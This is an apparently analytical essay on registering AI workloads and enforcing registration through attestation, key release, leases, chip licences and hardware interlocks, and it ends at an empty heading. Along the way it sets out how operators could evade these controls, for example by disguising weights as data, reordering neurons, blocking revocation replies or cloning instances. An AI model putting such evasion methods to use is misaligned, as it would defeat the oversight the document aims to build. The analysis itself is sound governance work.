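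A new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request, changes neither *I* nor *W* if it arrives with the request. That is sensible for a model service with thousands of customers, but the freight agent's prompt might determine which carriers it may pay, so the agent's own registration should probably include the prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs, and refuses to run it if any of them differ. This has run only in a simulation, where the checks take place inside the same process and don't cover the program file, the container or the host. Exact hashes are also awkward for prompts. A prompt that includes today's date has a new hash every day, so the registry would have to approve a template.

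Adding a tool at run time, such as a payment service on another company's computer, doesn't change any measurement in the example either, though it arguably should if the agent can now spend money. Omega enforces a written policy on which tools and servers an agent may use, and it does this outside the agent so that the agent cannot edit the policy. The attestation includes the policy's hash, so permitting a new tool produces a new measurement. The owner of a remote tool could still change what it does without changing its name.

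### How much one registration should cover

Many inference servers will load any model the user names. If a registry approved such a server by its image alone, the server would pass attestation with any model, registered or not. The server could extend RTMR3 with the hash of each model before loading that model. But software can't reset the register, so after several changes its value depends on every model loaded so far. The verifier would need a log to work out which model came last, and would have to trust the server to have unloaded the others.

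Fixing the model at launch would be simpler. TDX has a 48-byte field that nobody can change once the virtual machine is running, and Linux kernel documentation lists workload-specific configuration as an example use. The field could hold *W*, and the server could refuse any other model. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses a related method for parties who distrust each other. They lock a manifest of what the virtual machine will accept, and the virtual machine signs it with a key whose hash appears in the CPU report. With either method, changing models would require restarting the virtual machine, which would be inconvenient for a company that serves dozens of small models.

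An agent that writes and runs its own code is harder to register, because no reference value can exist for a program nobody has written yet. IMA could hash each new program file, but the verifier would have nothing to compare the hash with. Code that the agent passes straight to an interpreter may never become a file for IMA to hash. The registry could approve the sandbox, an enclosed environment with fixed limits on network access and tools, but it could not identify what runs inside. The freight company's helper agents would be in this category. If one of them used the registered model service, the registry would detect the service and perhaps more traffic, but no new workload.

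A thousand agents could each be measured separately if each ran in its own confidential virtual machine, but Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine takes about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 per host. Their system, Omega, runs many agents in one virtual machine and measures each agent's code, model, adjustments and policy separately. In their tests, an agent started about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine. A registry could then keep one entry for the platform and one for each agent.

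Stopping one of those agents would depend on Omega's software, however, because the hardware identifies only the virtual machine. The separation between Omega's layers is also less complete than the measurements. The design uses hardware privilege levels to protect the platform from the agents, but the prototype was built and tested without them. Bodea and colleagues verified the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, assuming that the CPU and GPU reports are sound.

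The model service therefore looks like the most practical thing to register on accelerators, and it also changes less often than the agents that call it. A separate registry could track the agents, though with weaker proof.

### Identity and behaviour

The agent that paid a fraudulent carrier would have passed every check described so far. Its software, model and prompt could all have been the registered ones. A measurement identifies software, but the same software can behave well or badly depending on its inputs.

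*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a similar point about agents with secret code. Attestation ties a result to particular code, but does not show that the code has any property the verifier cares about. As a partial remedy, the survey describes tying an audit of the code to its hash, so that anyone who later sees an attestation with that hash can rely on the audit without reading the code. This works best for properties an auditor can establish by inspection, but nobody can read a language model's weights and list everything it will do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that instead attest a model's test results for performance, fairness or safety. Attestation ties those results to the right model, but the model may still act differently outside the test.

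Another approach is to attest what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS checks whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorised job, and looks for suspicious patterns across agents that share a cluster. Such a system might have caught the freight agent's payment if the constraints had included approved carriers.

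A registry meant to find and stop AI systems can do much of this using only their identities. The freight company can shut down every copy of its agent without predicting what the agent will do next. Behaviour matters more when somebody decides whether a workload should be registered.

### Certificates for past work

The checks above concern what a machine is running now. A workload certificate is a signed record of what the machine ran earlier. It can show, for example, that a certain model was produced from certain code and data. A registry could ask for a certificate before accepting a new model.

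*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a working system that issues certificates showing which code ran on which files. A small controller program runs in its own protected environment and creates a key pair when it starts. A hash of the public key goes into the controller's attestation report. The controller then starts a confidential virtual machine and sends it the owner's confidential files and the code that will examine them. The virtual machine hashes both, runs the code without network access and hashes the output. The controller signs all the hashes, along with estimates of the machine's location and energy use. Anyone can check the certificate later without seeing the files, even if the virtual machine no longer exists.

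Akkus and Rimac tried this on a cloud machine with an H100. Running a benchmark on a language model with 135 million parameters took about 65 minutes and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. Their twelve examples cover dataset statistics, model benchmarks and software builds or checks, but none is a training run. Akkus and Rimac also assume that the owner and the service provider don't collude. The owner requests each certificate, so a developer could certify three models and not disclose a fourth.

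*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes workload certificates that a developer could not leave out. Secure boot would keep system software in place on every chip, and that software would issue a certificate for each workload. Chips could store a count of their certificates in protected memory, which would reveal whether any were missing. A verifier could also compare the computing time the certificates cover with the total available. A developer with 1,000 accelerators running for 30 days has 720,000 accelerator-hours to account for, so if the certificates cover only 600,000, the verifier can ask about the other 120,000. In clusters that mix participating and non-participating chips, each participating chip could require a certificate from its neighbours, or the main CPU could list every chip in the cluster. Only a limited version of such certificates exists so far.

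Nobody has yet found a way to verify the developer's declaration of where the model and data are. The system software can't simply treat the file a cluster outputs as the model it trained, because a developer could hide the real weights inside something that looks harmless. Training code could also overwrite the model with weights computed elsewhere and smuggled in as training data. The certificate would then list the correct code and data but wouldn't show where the model came from. The suggested checks look for signs of ordinary training. They test whether the code has the structure of gradient descent (the standard training method), whether the supposed weights are involved when chips exchange and combine their updates, and whether the text has normal word frequencies. Each check makes cheating harder, but a developer who knows the checks can design around them.

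Reordering the neurons within a layer of a model changes the file's hash but not the function the model computes. This disguise would get around a list of banned models, but under a registration rule the reordered model has no entry and doesn't run. An evader would have a better chance with a registered program that opens a large "customer database" and uses part of it as the weights of a second model. The program and its declared model would still match their registered hashes. To catch this, the registry would have to examine each program before approving it, or accept only a few inference servers that it had already examined and that load only the registered weights.

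## Withholding keys from unregistered workloads

A registry can act on a bad or missing attestation report only if it controls something the workload needs, such as the decryption key for an AI model's weights. In a scheme called key release, the model's owner keeps the weights encrypted, and a service called a key broker gives the key only to machines that pass attestation. If the broker also required a valid registration, unregistered workloads would not get the key.

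Most of the parts are already in everyday use. When a Microsoft Azure confidential virtual machine boots, it sends a report of its firmware to an attestation service, which issues a token if the measurements are right. The token releases the keys that unlock the machine's virtual security chip, to which Azure can bind the disk encryption keys.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose the freight company encrypts its model with a 256-bit key. The encrypted file may be several hundred gigabytes, and the company can store it anywhere, because it is useless without those 32 bytes. The company arranges for a broker to control the key, with a policy stating which workloads may have it. A server that wants to run the model then goes through these steps:

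1. The server downloads the encrypted weights and starts a confidential virtual machine, which creates a new key pair in its protected memory.
2. The broker sends a nonce. The server returns its CPU and GPU reports, bound to the nonce and the new public key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. The broker looks up the workload in the registry and checks that its entry is valid, has not expired and permits this hardware.
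5. The broker applies the policy for this particular key. A registered translation model, for example, has no reason to receive the freight model's key.
6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the server's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the model's key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and sends the weights to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

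An operator who passes off another machine's report as its own can't read the broker's response, because only the other machine can decrypt it. Even a legitimate release doesn't give the operator a readable copy of the weights. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights stay protected on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the connections between them.

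Azure offers most of this to its customers. The key's owner creates the key with a release policy and stores it in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. As Microsoft describes the process, the virtual machine gets a signed token from the attestation service and passes it to Azure Key Vault. If the token satisfies the policy, Key Vault encrypts the key for the virtual machine.

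The sample policy in Microsoft's instructions, however, checks only that the processor is a genuine AMD processor with the right protection and that the virtual machine meets Azure's own requirements. It would release the key whatever model the machine was about to run. A stricter policy could check the launch measurement, which is also in the token. But a policy can only test whether a value equals a fixed one, so it cannot look anything up in a registry. Someone would have to rewrite the policy whenever a registration changed, or put another broker in front of Key Vault to do the lookup. The sample output also marks the policy as changeable, so whoever manages the key could presumably loosen it later.

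*C8s* comes closer to what a registry needs. It is a version of Kubernetes, software for distributing programs across a cluster of machines. Its broker releases a key only when the virtual machine has an approved measurement and recent enough firmware, the container image is on a signed list, and the key's policy allows this combination. A registry could supply the signed list.

In the recommended mode, the C8s broker never handles the key in readable form. It forwards the server's report to a service run by the key's owner, which checks the report again and encrypts the key for that server. The owner can therefore refuse any individual release. Some customers' key storage cannot encrypt a key for an arbitrary server, so the broker fetches the readable key and passes it on. An attacker who had broken into the broker could then read the key.

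The company behind C8s found that checking the whole machine wasn't enough. Two containers on the same machine share one attestation report, so either could have requested the other's key. In the worked example from Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the broker therefore checks the container's image and the arguments used to start it. A container with the same image but different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key. Checking the arguments is useful because an argument often determines which model an inference server loads.

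More than one party can set conditions on the release of keys. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that combines a model with a private file of LoRA adjustments, called an adapter. The adapter's owner and the client each send their own challenge and check the platform, the application and the link between the report and the current session. The owner sends the adapter's key, and the client sends its request, only after these checks pass. A registry could perhaps join such a scheme as a third party whose approval the service would also need.

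### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attaching release conditions to a model. It is for companies that want to run a model on their own servers when the model's builder doesn't want them to have a copy. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software and the evidence that the hardware must provide. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

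This is already close to a registration that hardware could enforce, and a registry could act as the custodian. But the broker must hold its own trusted copy of the manifest. Otherwise someone could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with the request.

Siddique demonstrates the broker's decision with two requests. The broker releases the key for the first, which reports an approved measurement, and refuses the second because its changed measurement isn't on the list. Both reports are synthetic and the key is a placeholder, so the demonstration tests the broker's logic without loading a model or using protected hardware.

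The public test suite has similar limits. Its 91 checks use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. Those runs are better evidence that the protocol works on real chips, but the public demo doesn't repeat them.

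The broker decides whether software is approved, but approved software can still be unsafe, even on real hardware. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with an export function. If the builder approves the program without noticing the function, the customer can pass every check and then export the weights. Pogorelec adds that a valid signature doesn't reveal whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

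### Does withholding the key stop the workload?

The case for enforcing registration this way is a short argument:

- The workload cannot run without a secret, such as the key to its weights.
- Neither the secret nor what it unlocks exists anywhere else in usable form.
- Only registered workloads receive the secret.
- Therefore, no unregistered copy can run.

Withholding keys can stop an unregistered workload from running. Suppose a model company licenses an encrypted model to a freight company, and a contractor copies the freight company's agent, including the model, to a rented machine. The contractor would have the encrypted file but no registration for that machine, so the key broker would refuse the key and the copy would not start.

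Suppose the freight company used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The workload would then need no secret, so encrypting the company's own copy would not restrict it. Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware.

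The company could still encrypt an adapter it had trained itself. Without the adapter, the contractor's copy might be worse at booking freight, but it could go on paying the fraudulent carrier. For this agent, the company would do better to withhold the password to the payment account. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends tying credentials to an approved runtime and a limited set of actions. An unregistered copy would then run but couldn't pay anyone. Withholding credentials wouldn't restrain a model that needs no account, such as one that writes malware on its owner's machine.

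Withholding keys doesn't stop someone who has stolen a decrypted copy of the model's weights, because they can use it without a key from the broker. Changing the key afterwards protects only the newly encrypted file. A model usually exists in unencrypted form during training and testing, and perhaps in backups, so there are many chances for it to be stolen before anyone sets up key release.

Governments have begun to require better protection of model weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027, to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised access. Such laws should make theft rarer, but key release works only if the weights stay secret for as long as the registry is meant to control the model, and a single leak defeats it permanently.

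Key release is weakest against an operator that trains its own model, because that operator starts with unencrypted weights. It could encrypt them, give the key to a registry's broker and promise to delete every other copy, but I know of no way to prove that it has done so.

 

The operator could instead train inside a protected environment, so that the weights left it only in encrypted form. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that covers training as well as inference. Software inside the virtual machine measures the machine-learning program, and an attestation service checks that measurement against a policy before releasing any keys. But a developer with its own accelerators, code and data could train the same model on ordinary machines. Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", which serves no purpose when the same company is both builder and customer.

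The remaining premise, that only registered workloads receive the secret, depends on who runs the broker. In C8s, the cluster's operator signs the list of approved software. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own data from a cloud provider, but an operator that a registry wanted to restrain could add any software to the list. To prevent this, the registry would have to sign the list instead, and the key's owner would have to accept that.

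Key release therefore controls access to a particular asset, such as one company's model or one payment account, but not use of the chip. If the broker refuses to release the freight model's key, the GPU still works, and the operator can load an open-weight model on it instead. The people running a registry could control the keys to a thousand models without knowing what any given accelerator was doing.

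### Gates in the cluster

A cluster's own software can block many more workloads than withholding keys can. Large clusters have a scheduler that assigns each job to a machine. A check during scheduling, or on the machine just before the job starts, can reject every unregistered job. This check works whether or not the weights are secret, so it also covers open-weight models and models the operator trained itself.

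In *C8s*, when the protected boundary surrounds a whole machine, a component on that machine intercepts every container launch and compares the image's hash with the signed list. If the hash isn't on the list, the container doesn't start, even if the cluster's management software tries to launch it.

Such gates can apply rules about models as well as software. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that rejected a properly signed model because of its licence. The cluster read the licence from an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model contains and where it came from. The list could also include a registration number for the cluster to check. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that weights, adapters, datasets and software packages must pass before they enter a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment.

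All of this works only if the administrator cooperates, because an administrator can usually switch the policy off, start a program without going through the scheduler, or take a machine out of the cluster. C8s makes tampering easier to detect by including the gate in what the hardware measures. If an administrator removes the gate, the machine's measurement will be wrong and the machine will receive no keys and no certificates for communicating with the rest of the cluster, but its GPUs will still run whatever the administrator loads.

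A registry could combine the two methods by releasing valuable keys only to machines with the gate installed. A company that wanted to run a licensed frontier model would then have to accept a gate that refused unregistered jobs on the same machine. This might work quite well for companies that depend on other people's models, but it would not affect a machine whose operator never requested a key for it.

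Cloud providers are another promising place for a gate, because the administrator and the customer are different parties. A provider that required registration could have refused to run the contractor's copy without needing the contractor's cooperation. But a customer who rents a whole physical machine controls what starts on it. The provider also can't see which programs a customer starts inside a confidential virtual machine after it launches, so it would have to require an approved image that contained the gate.

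### Counting copies

A hash identifies a workload but doesn't distinguish between copies of it. If the freight company registers forty copies and someone starts a forty-first on permitted hardware, all forty-one have the same measurements. A broker that checked only those measurements would give the key to the unregistered copy too.

The protected environment cannot solve this alone, because it cannot tell whether other copies of itself are running. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposals based on SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. About 20% were insecure against cloning. Some of these used counters that stopped an attacker from restoring old data but not from running a second copy alongside the first.

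The broker can do the counting instead. *SinClave* (2023) adds a page of memory to each protected program as the system builds it, which gives every instance its own measurement. The verifier attests each instance only once, so a clone that presents the same identity gets no secrets. *EnclaveX* applies the idea to confidential virtual machines with GPUs. The attestation service receives an identifier for each virtual machine in advance, and marks that machine and its GPUs as attested after accepting their reports.

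With this kind of record, a registration could state a maximum number of copies. The freight company would also get the list it lacked at the beginning, and the contractor's copy would be on it if that copy had requested a key. Gomes includes single-instance enforcement among the hardware measures against covert large-scale deployment. The method would miss copies made from readable weights. It also counts virtual machines or protected programs, so a hundred agents sharing one model server would appear as one entry.

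If one of the forty servers crashes, its replacement looks like an extra copy, because the broker cannot distinguish a server that has stopped from one that has lost its connection. One solution is to make every permission expire, so that the broker can safely free a server's place once its permission has run out.

### How long a revoked copy can run

A lease is a permission that lapses unless the holder renews it. Leases deal with changes after attestation, such as a newly discovered security flaw or a withdrawn registration. Microsoft's guidance on edge AI treats key release as a renewable lease that expires when new evidence no longer matches the approved state.

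Suppose each copy of the freight agent's model has a 10-minute lease and renews it every 5 minutes. When the staff discover the fraud and the registry revokes the entry, each copy has between 5 and 10 minutes left, because it last renewed its lease within the past 5 minutes. If the agent pays the fraudulent carrier every two minutes, it can make at most about five more payments. The contractor's forgotten copy also stops within 10 minutes, even if nobody has found it.

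A copy could stop before its lease expired. It would try to renew within 5 minutes, and the broker's reply would report that the registry had revoked the entry. But an operator who wanted to keep the copy running could block that reply, and the copy would get no answer, as if the broker were unreachable. Revocation is therefore guaranteed to stop the copy only when the lease expires. If the broker also relied on registry answers up to 5 minutes old, the limit would rise from 10 minutes to 15.

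The broker must also require new evidence at each renewal. Azure's attestation tokens are valid for 8 hours, according to Microsoft. A broker that accepted the same token throughout that time could keep renewing 10-minute leases for a machine that had changed hours earlier.

Short leases make registry outages more disruptive. If the registry goes down for 30 minutes, no copy can renew its lease. Every copy of every registered workload stops between 5 and 10 minutes into the outage and stays down for the remaining 20 to 25 minutes. A company with 8,000 GPUs would lose about 3,000 GPU-hours, plus the time it takes to reload the models while every server requests its key at once.

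A longer lease avoids this but delays revocation. If a lease lasts *L* minutes and copies renew every *r* minutes, a revoked copy can run for up to *L* minutes, and all copies are sure to survive an outage of up to *L* − *r* minutes. With renewal every 5 minutes, the choices look like this:

| Lease | Longest time a revoked copy can run | Longest outage that every copy survives | Effect of a 30-minute outage |
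|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | All copies stop for 20 to 25 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | No running copy stops |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours 55 minutes | No running copy stops |

No new copy can start during the outage, regardless of the lease. A registry could reduce the problem by running several brokers in different places, though a fault in their shared software could still stop them all.

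Certificates in *C8s* last for hours, so if its broker fails, running workloads continue until their certificates expire, but new workloads cannot join. C8s runs at least two copies of the broker to make such an outage less likely. If all the copies fail together, they lose the signing key they keep in memory, and the operator has to set up and attest a new broker by hand.

An AI system on a ship or in a remote factory might be offline for days, and Microsoft notes that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation. A registry would have to give such a site a long lease and accept delayed revocation, or let the system stop whenever it lost its connection.

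### What makes an expired copy stop

The calculations above assume that a copy stops when its lease runs out, but the broker can't make it stop. The broker can only refuse the next request for a key, not recall one it has already released. By the time the registry revokes the entry, the key is in the virtual machine's memory and the decrypted model is in the GPU's memory, where it no longer needs the key to run.

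If nothing on the server enforces the expiry date, revocation takes effect only when the server restarts, which might not happen for months on a stable inference server. A restart clears the protected memory, so the server has to request the key again, and the broker denies the request.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the Weight Custody Manifest requires the serving program to stop answering requests and erase its key if it fails to renew on schedule. The operator can't delete that rule from the program, because the changed program would have a different measurement and would never have received the key.

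The program still has to carry out the rule correctly. Siddique warns that a Python program can record that it has wiped a key while the key is still in the machine's memory. The program also has to erase the decrypted weights, or the operator may find a way to use them. Finally, it needs a clock that the operator doesn't control. If it took the time from the host, the operator could hold the clock back and the lease would never expire.

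Other machines can also enforce the expiry. In C8s, a workload whose certificate has lapsed can no longer join the encrypted connections between attested machines. The freight company's model server would keep running but receive no more requests, which is enough to stop payments. A training job that fits on one server might not need any connections, so it could still finish.

Even when the serving program erases everything on time, the accelerator can still be used for other work. The operator can shut down the virtual machine, reset the GPU and start a program that doesn't use leases. To prevent that, the accelerator itself would have to check for permission and stop computing without it.

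## Chips that stop computing without a licence

A compute licence is a signed authorisation. Without one, the chip stops or slows its own computation. If a GPU needed a licence for all its work, an operator who couldn't get a decryption key couldn't run anything else on it either.

A licence could permit a particular chip to run, a certain quantity of computation, or a named workload. Suppose the contractor's forgotten copy of the freight company's model sits on a rented GPU:

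| What the licence permits | What the chip has to check | Could the contractor's copy run? |
|---|---|---|
| This chip may run | A signature and the chip's identity | Yes, on any licensed chip |
| This much computation | The same, plus a meter of the work done | Yes, until the allowance ran out |
| This workload | The program and model as well | No, since it has no registration for that machine |

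Only a licence that specifies the workload enforces registration. The most detailed designs are for the other two kinds of licence, probably because they grew out of export controls and worries about very large training runs. For those purposes, who has the chips and how much they compute matter more than which model they run.

### Offline licensing

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip checks its own licence without a network connection. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's survey of 20 governance mechanisms, a GPU in this scheme would drop to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expired.

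A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would then have the computing power of 100, which is too little to train a very large model but enough to run a small agent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the speed of an H100 as about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and its memory traffic as about 3 terabytes a second. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, so at 1% of that speed a model with 8 billion parameters could produce up to about 1,200 tokens a second. If the fallback also cut memory traffic to 1%, the model would produce about 4 tokens a second, because the chip has to read all 8 gigabytes of weights for each token. The freight agent could still send a payment instruction within a minute or two, so a registry would want the fallback for unregistered work to be zero or very close to it.

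RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, which is already on sale. Byrne explains in *It’s On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that Intel disables some features in certain Xeon server processors and lets buyers pay to activate them after purchase. Intel's documentation also describes an attestation service for the On Demand hardware and its firmware. Technology for changing what a chip can do after its sale is therefore already in ordinary commercial use. But an Intel customer who never pays for the extra features still has a working processor, whereas the owner of an accelerator with an expired compute licence would have a nearly useless chip, and so a much stronger reason to attack the lock.

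Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The licence contains the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and the regulator signs it. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

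1. It looks in its protected memory for a licence, and computes nothing until it has a valid one.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the identifier is its own, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

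The chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an operator can't remove the licence check as easily as one in the GPU's driver. The operator could still reinstall an older signed version without the check, so the update has to raise a counter in the chip that blocks earlier versions. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 has the necessary security features.

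The permanent record of used licences is harder. Petrie suggests storing it in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses and a five-year life could start a new licence only every 18 days on average. The chip also loses the rest of its allowance whenever it powers off, so one that restarted every week would need about 260 licences over five years. Alternatively, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a random challenge each time it starts, which the regulator then signs. The chip then needs no record of old licences, and its owner can't stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them.

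Sites without an internet connection could receive licences by hand. NVIDIA already has customers do this for some of its software, by downloading licences from a portal and uploading them to a disconnected server.

Petrie's design meters clock cycles only to decide when the chip should stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would meter floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI, so that training runs above a certain size would need renewed permission. A budget for each chip doesn't quite achieve this, because a chip's count of its own operations doesn't show whether they were part of a larger run. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, with each chip performing 10²². The same budgets would also allow 10,000 small, unrelated jobs.

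### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks sit among the ordinary logic. Each block controls some simple but necessary piece of work, such as an addition or the choice of which way to send a packet of data, and manages its own permission:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to the authoriser.
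2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one.
5. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on, so it does nothing useful until new licences arrive. Nobody has to send it a stop signal, which matters if the chip is offline and its location is unknown. A halted block spoils the whole computation, so an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

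The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add detectors for voltage attacks and defences against attackers who extract secrets by measuring power use. The concern about extracting secrets seems misplaced for the main design, which stores only a public key. Even if the blocks were four times larger, they would use 2% of the chip's transistors.

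Issuing the licences could be more of a burden. Petrie's security calculation assumes two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Each chip would also send out 160 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with several hundred blocks. None of this is impossible, but operators of isolated data centres may object to any regular outflow of random-looking data, because it could conceal other data.

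A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip it came from. An operator with 1,000 declared chips and 1,000 smuggled ones could submit nonces from the smuggled chips and use the licences there. The declared chips would then have no licences, so the authoriser would still control total computation, but not where it happened. A variant of the design builds each nonce from a permanent block identifier and a counter. A licence for such a nonce works on only one block of one chip, so a registry would need this variant to enforce the permitted-hardware field.

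The allowance measures use, so the chip has no fixed date for stopping. A licence that lasts 12 hours at full speed would last about a day at half speed. Petrie suggests licences long enough to last through several days without a connection, which slows revocation just as a long lease on a key does.

A security block cannot identify a model, because the registered freight model and an unregistered one consist of the same additions and routing decisions, in different orders and on different numbers. If the registry learned which GPU the contractor had rented, it could stop the forgotten copy by withholding that chip's licences, but this would also stop every other customer's work on the chip.

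### Renewing licences only for registered work

A licence that only switches a chip on could still help enforce registration if the regulator made renewal depend on how the chip had been used. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licensing firmware with software that proves which workloads have run. The owner would receive new licences only after auditors had seen evidence that past use followed the rules.

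If an operator's workload certificates didn't account for all the time its accelerators were available, the operator could ignore a registry's questions about the missing hours unless the chips needed a licence to run. A licensing system would let the registry withhold the licence, so the accelerators would stop computing until the operator answered.

This is probably the quickest way to use chip-level licences to support a registry, since the chip doesn't need to recognise workloads. But with week-long licences, an unregistered model could run for up to a week before the registry noticed. The arrangement also depends on the certificates, so an operator who could disguise an unregistered model as data for a registered program would still get its renewal. And a registry might hesitate to shut down 1,000 accelerators over a few missing hours, especially if hospitals or other essential services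 used them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Hardware has to inspect a workload to refuse it before it starts. In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a separate processor does this. The possible rules in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) include limits on the type and size of computation and compliance with a licensing scheme.

Petrie and Aarne's design has two main components. A guarantee processor, whose design outsiders can audit, monitors the accelerator and checks its work against the rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware against tampering. In the version that gives the strongest control, called an interlock, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor can therefore block a job, and the accelerator's own circuits don't have to be trustworthy.

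An interlock could enforce a limit on one training run across many chips, which separate budgets for each chip can't. Each interlock keeps a list of how many operations each accelerator has contributed to its data, and sends the list along with any data it passes on. The list records each accelerator's contribution separately so that no operations are counted twice. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would go wrong, because B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, the total is correctly 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such systems normally exchange.

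A developer could evade a limit on operations per run by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in later as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying outside data unless an auditor has approved it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

For recognising the workload itself, they discuss four methods, which would be of quite different value to a registry:

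- **Logs.** The hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. An auditor later compares them with full snapshots, code and data from the developer. This can expose unregistered work, but only afterwards.
- **Automatic scanning.** The guarantee processor classifies the work from signs such as power use, memory use and communication between chips. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but such signs suggest a type of workload and can't identify a particular model. An operator who doesn't mind being caught could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed.
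- **Declarations.** The developer declares each operation and the data it acts on, either in advance or as the work proceeds. The guarantee processor recomputes random samples to see whether the accelerator is doing what the developer declared.
- **A restricted interface.** The accelerator accepts work only through approved software, which can leave out forbidden functions or require the developer to state a model's size and structure.

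A declaration made in advance is the closest to registration, because the guarantee processor can examine the whole plan before anything runs. It suits models that always perform the same steps. Many large models, however, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through different parts of the network depending on its content. A fixed plan cannot describe those steps, so the developer would have to declare them as they happened. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would then produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for every guarantee processor to store in full, so the processors would have to divide up the checking.

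None of these methods checks whether a workload is registered, but an interlock could presumably do so by hashing the weights as they enter the accelerator and comparing the result with the registered hash. Confidential computing would interfere with this check, because a processor between the driver and the GPU would receive only ciphertext unless it also had the keys. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's implementation also blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly. To use both protections together, NVIDIA would need to redesign one to fit the other.

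The interlock's position affects which workloads it can block. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, because a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer could do it, including on existing machines. Network cards carry the traffic between servers, so they are a good place to monitor a large training run. But the freight company's model fits on one server and exchanges almost nothing with accelerators elsewhere. A replacement network card might be able to find the model by reading the GPU's memory, but the model wouldn't have passed through the card on its way there. Refusing small workloads would require an interlock closer to the accelerator, where it would have to handle far more traffic.

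### What inspection costs

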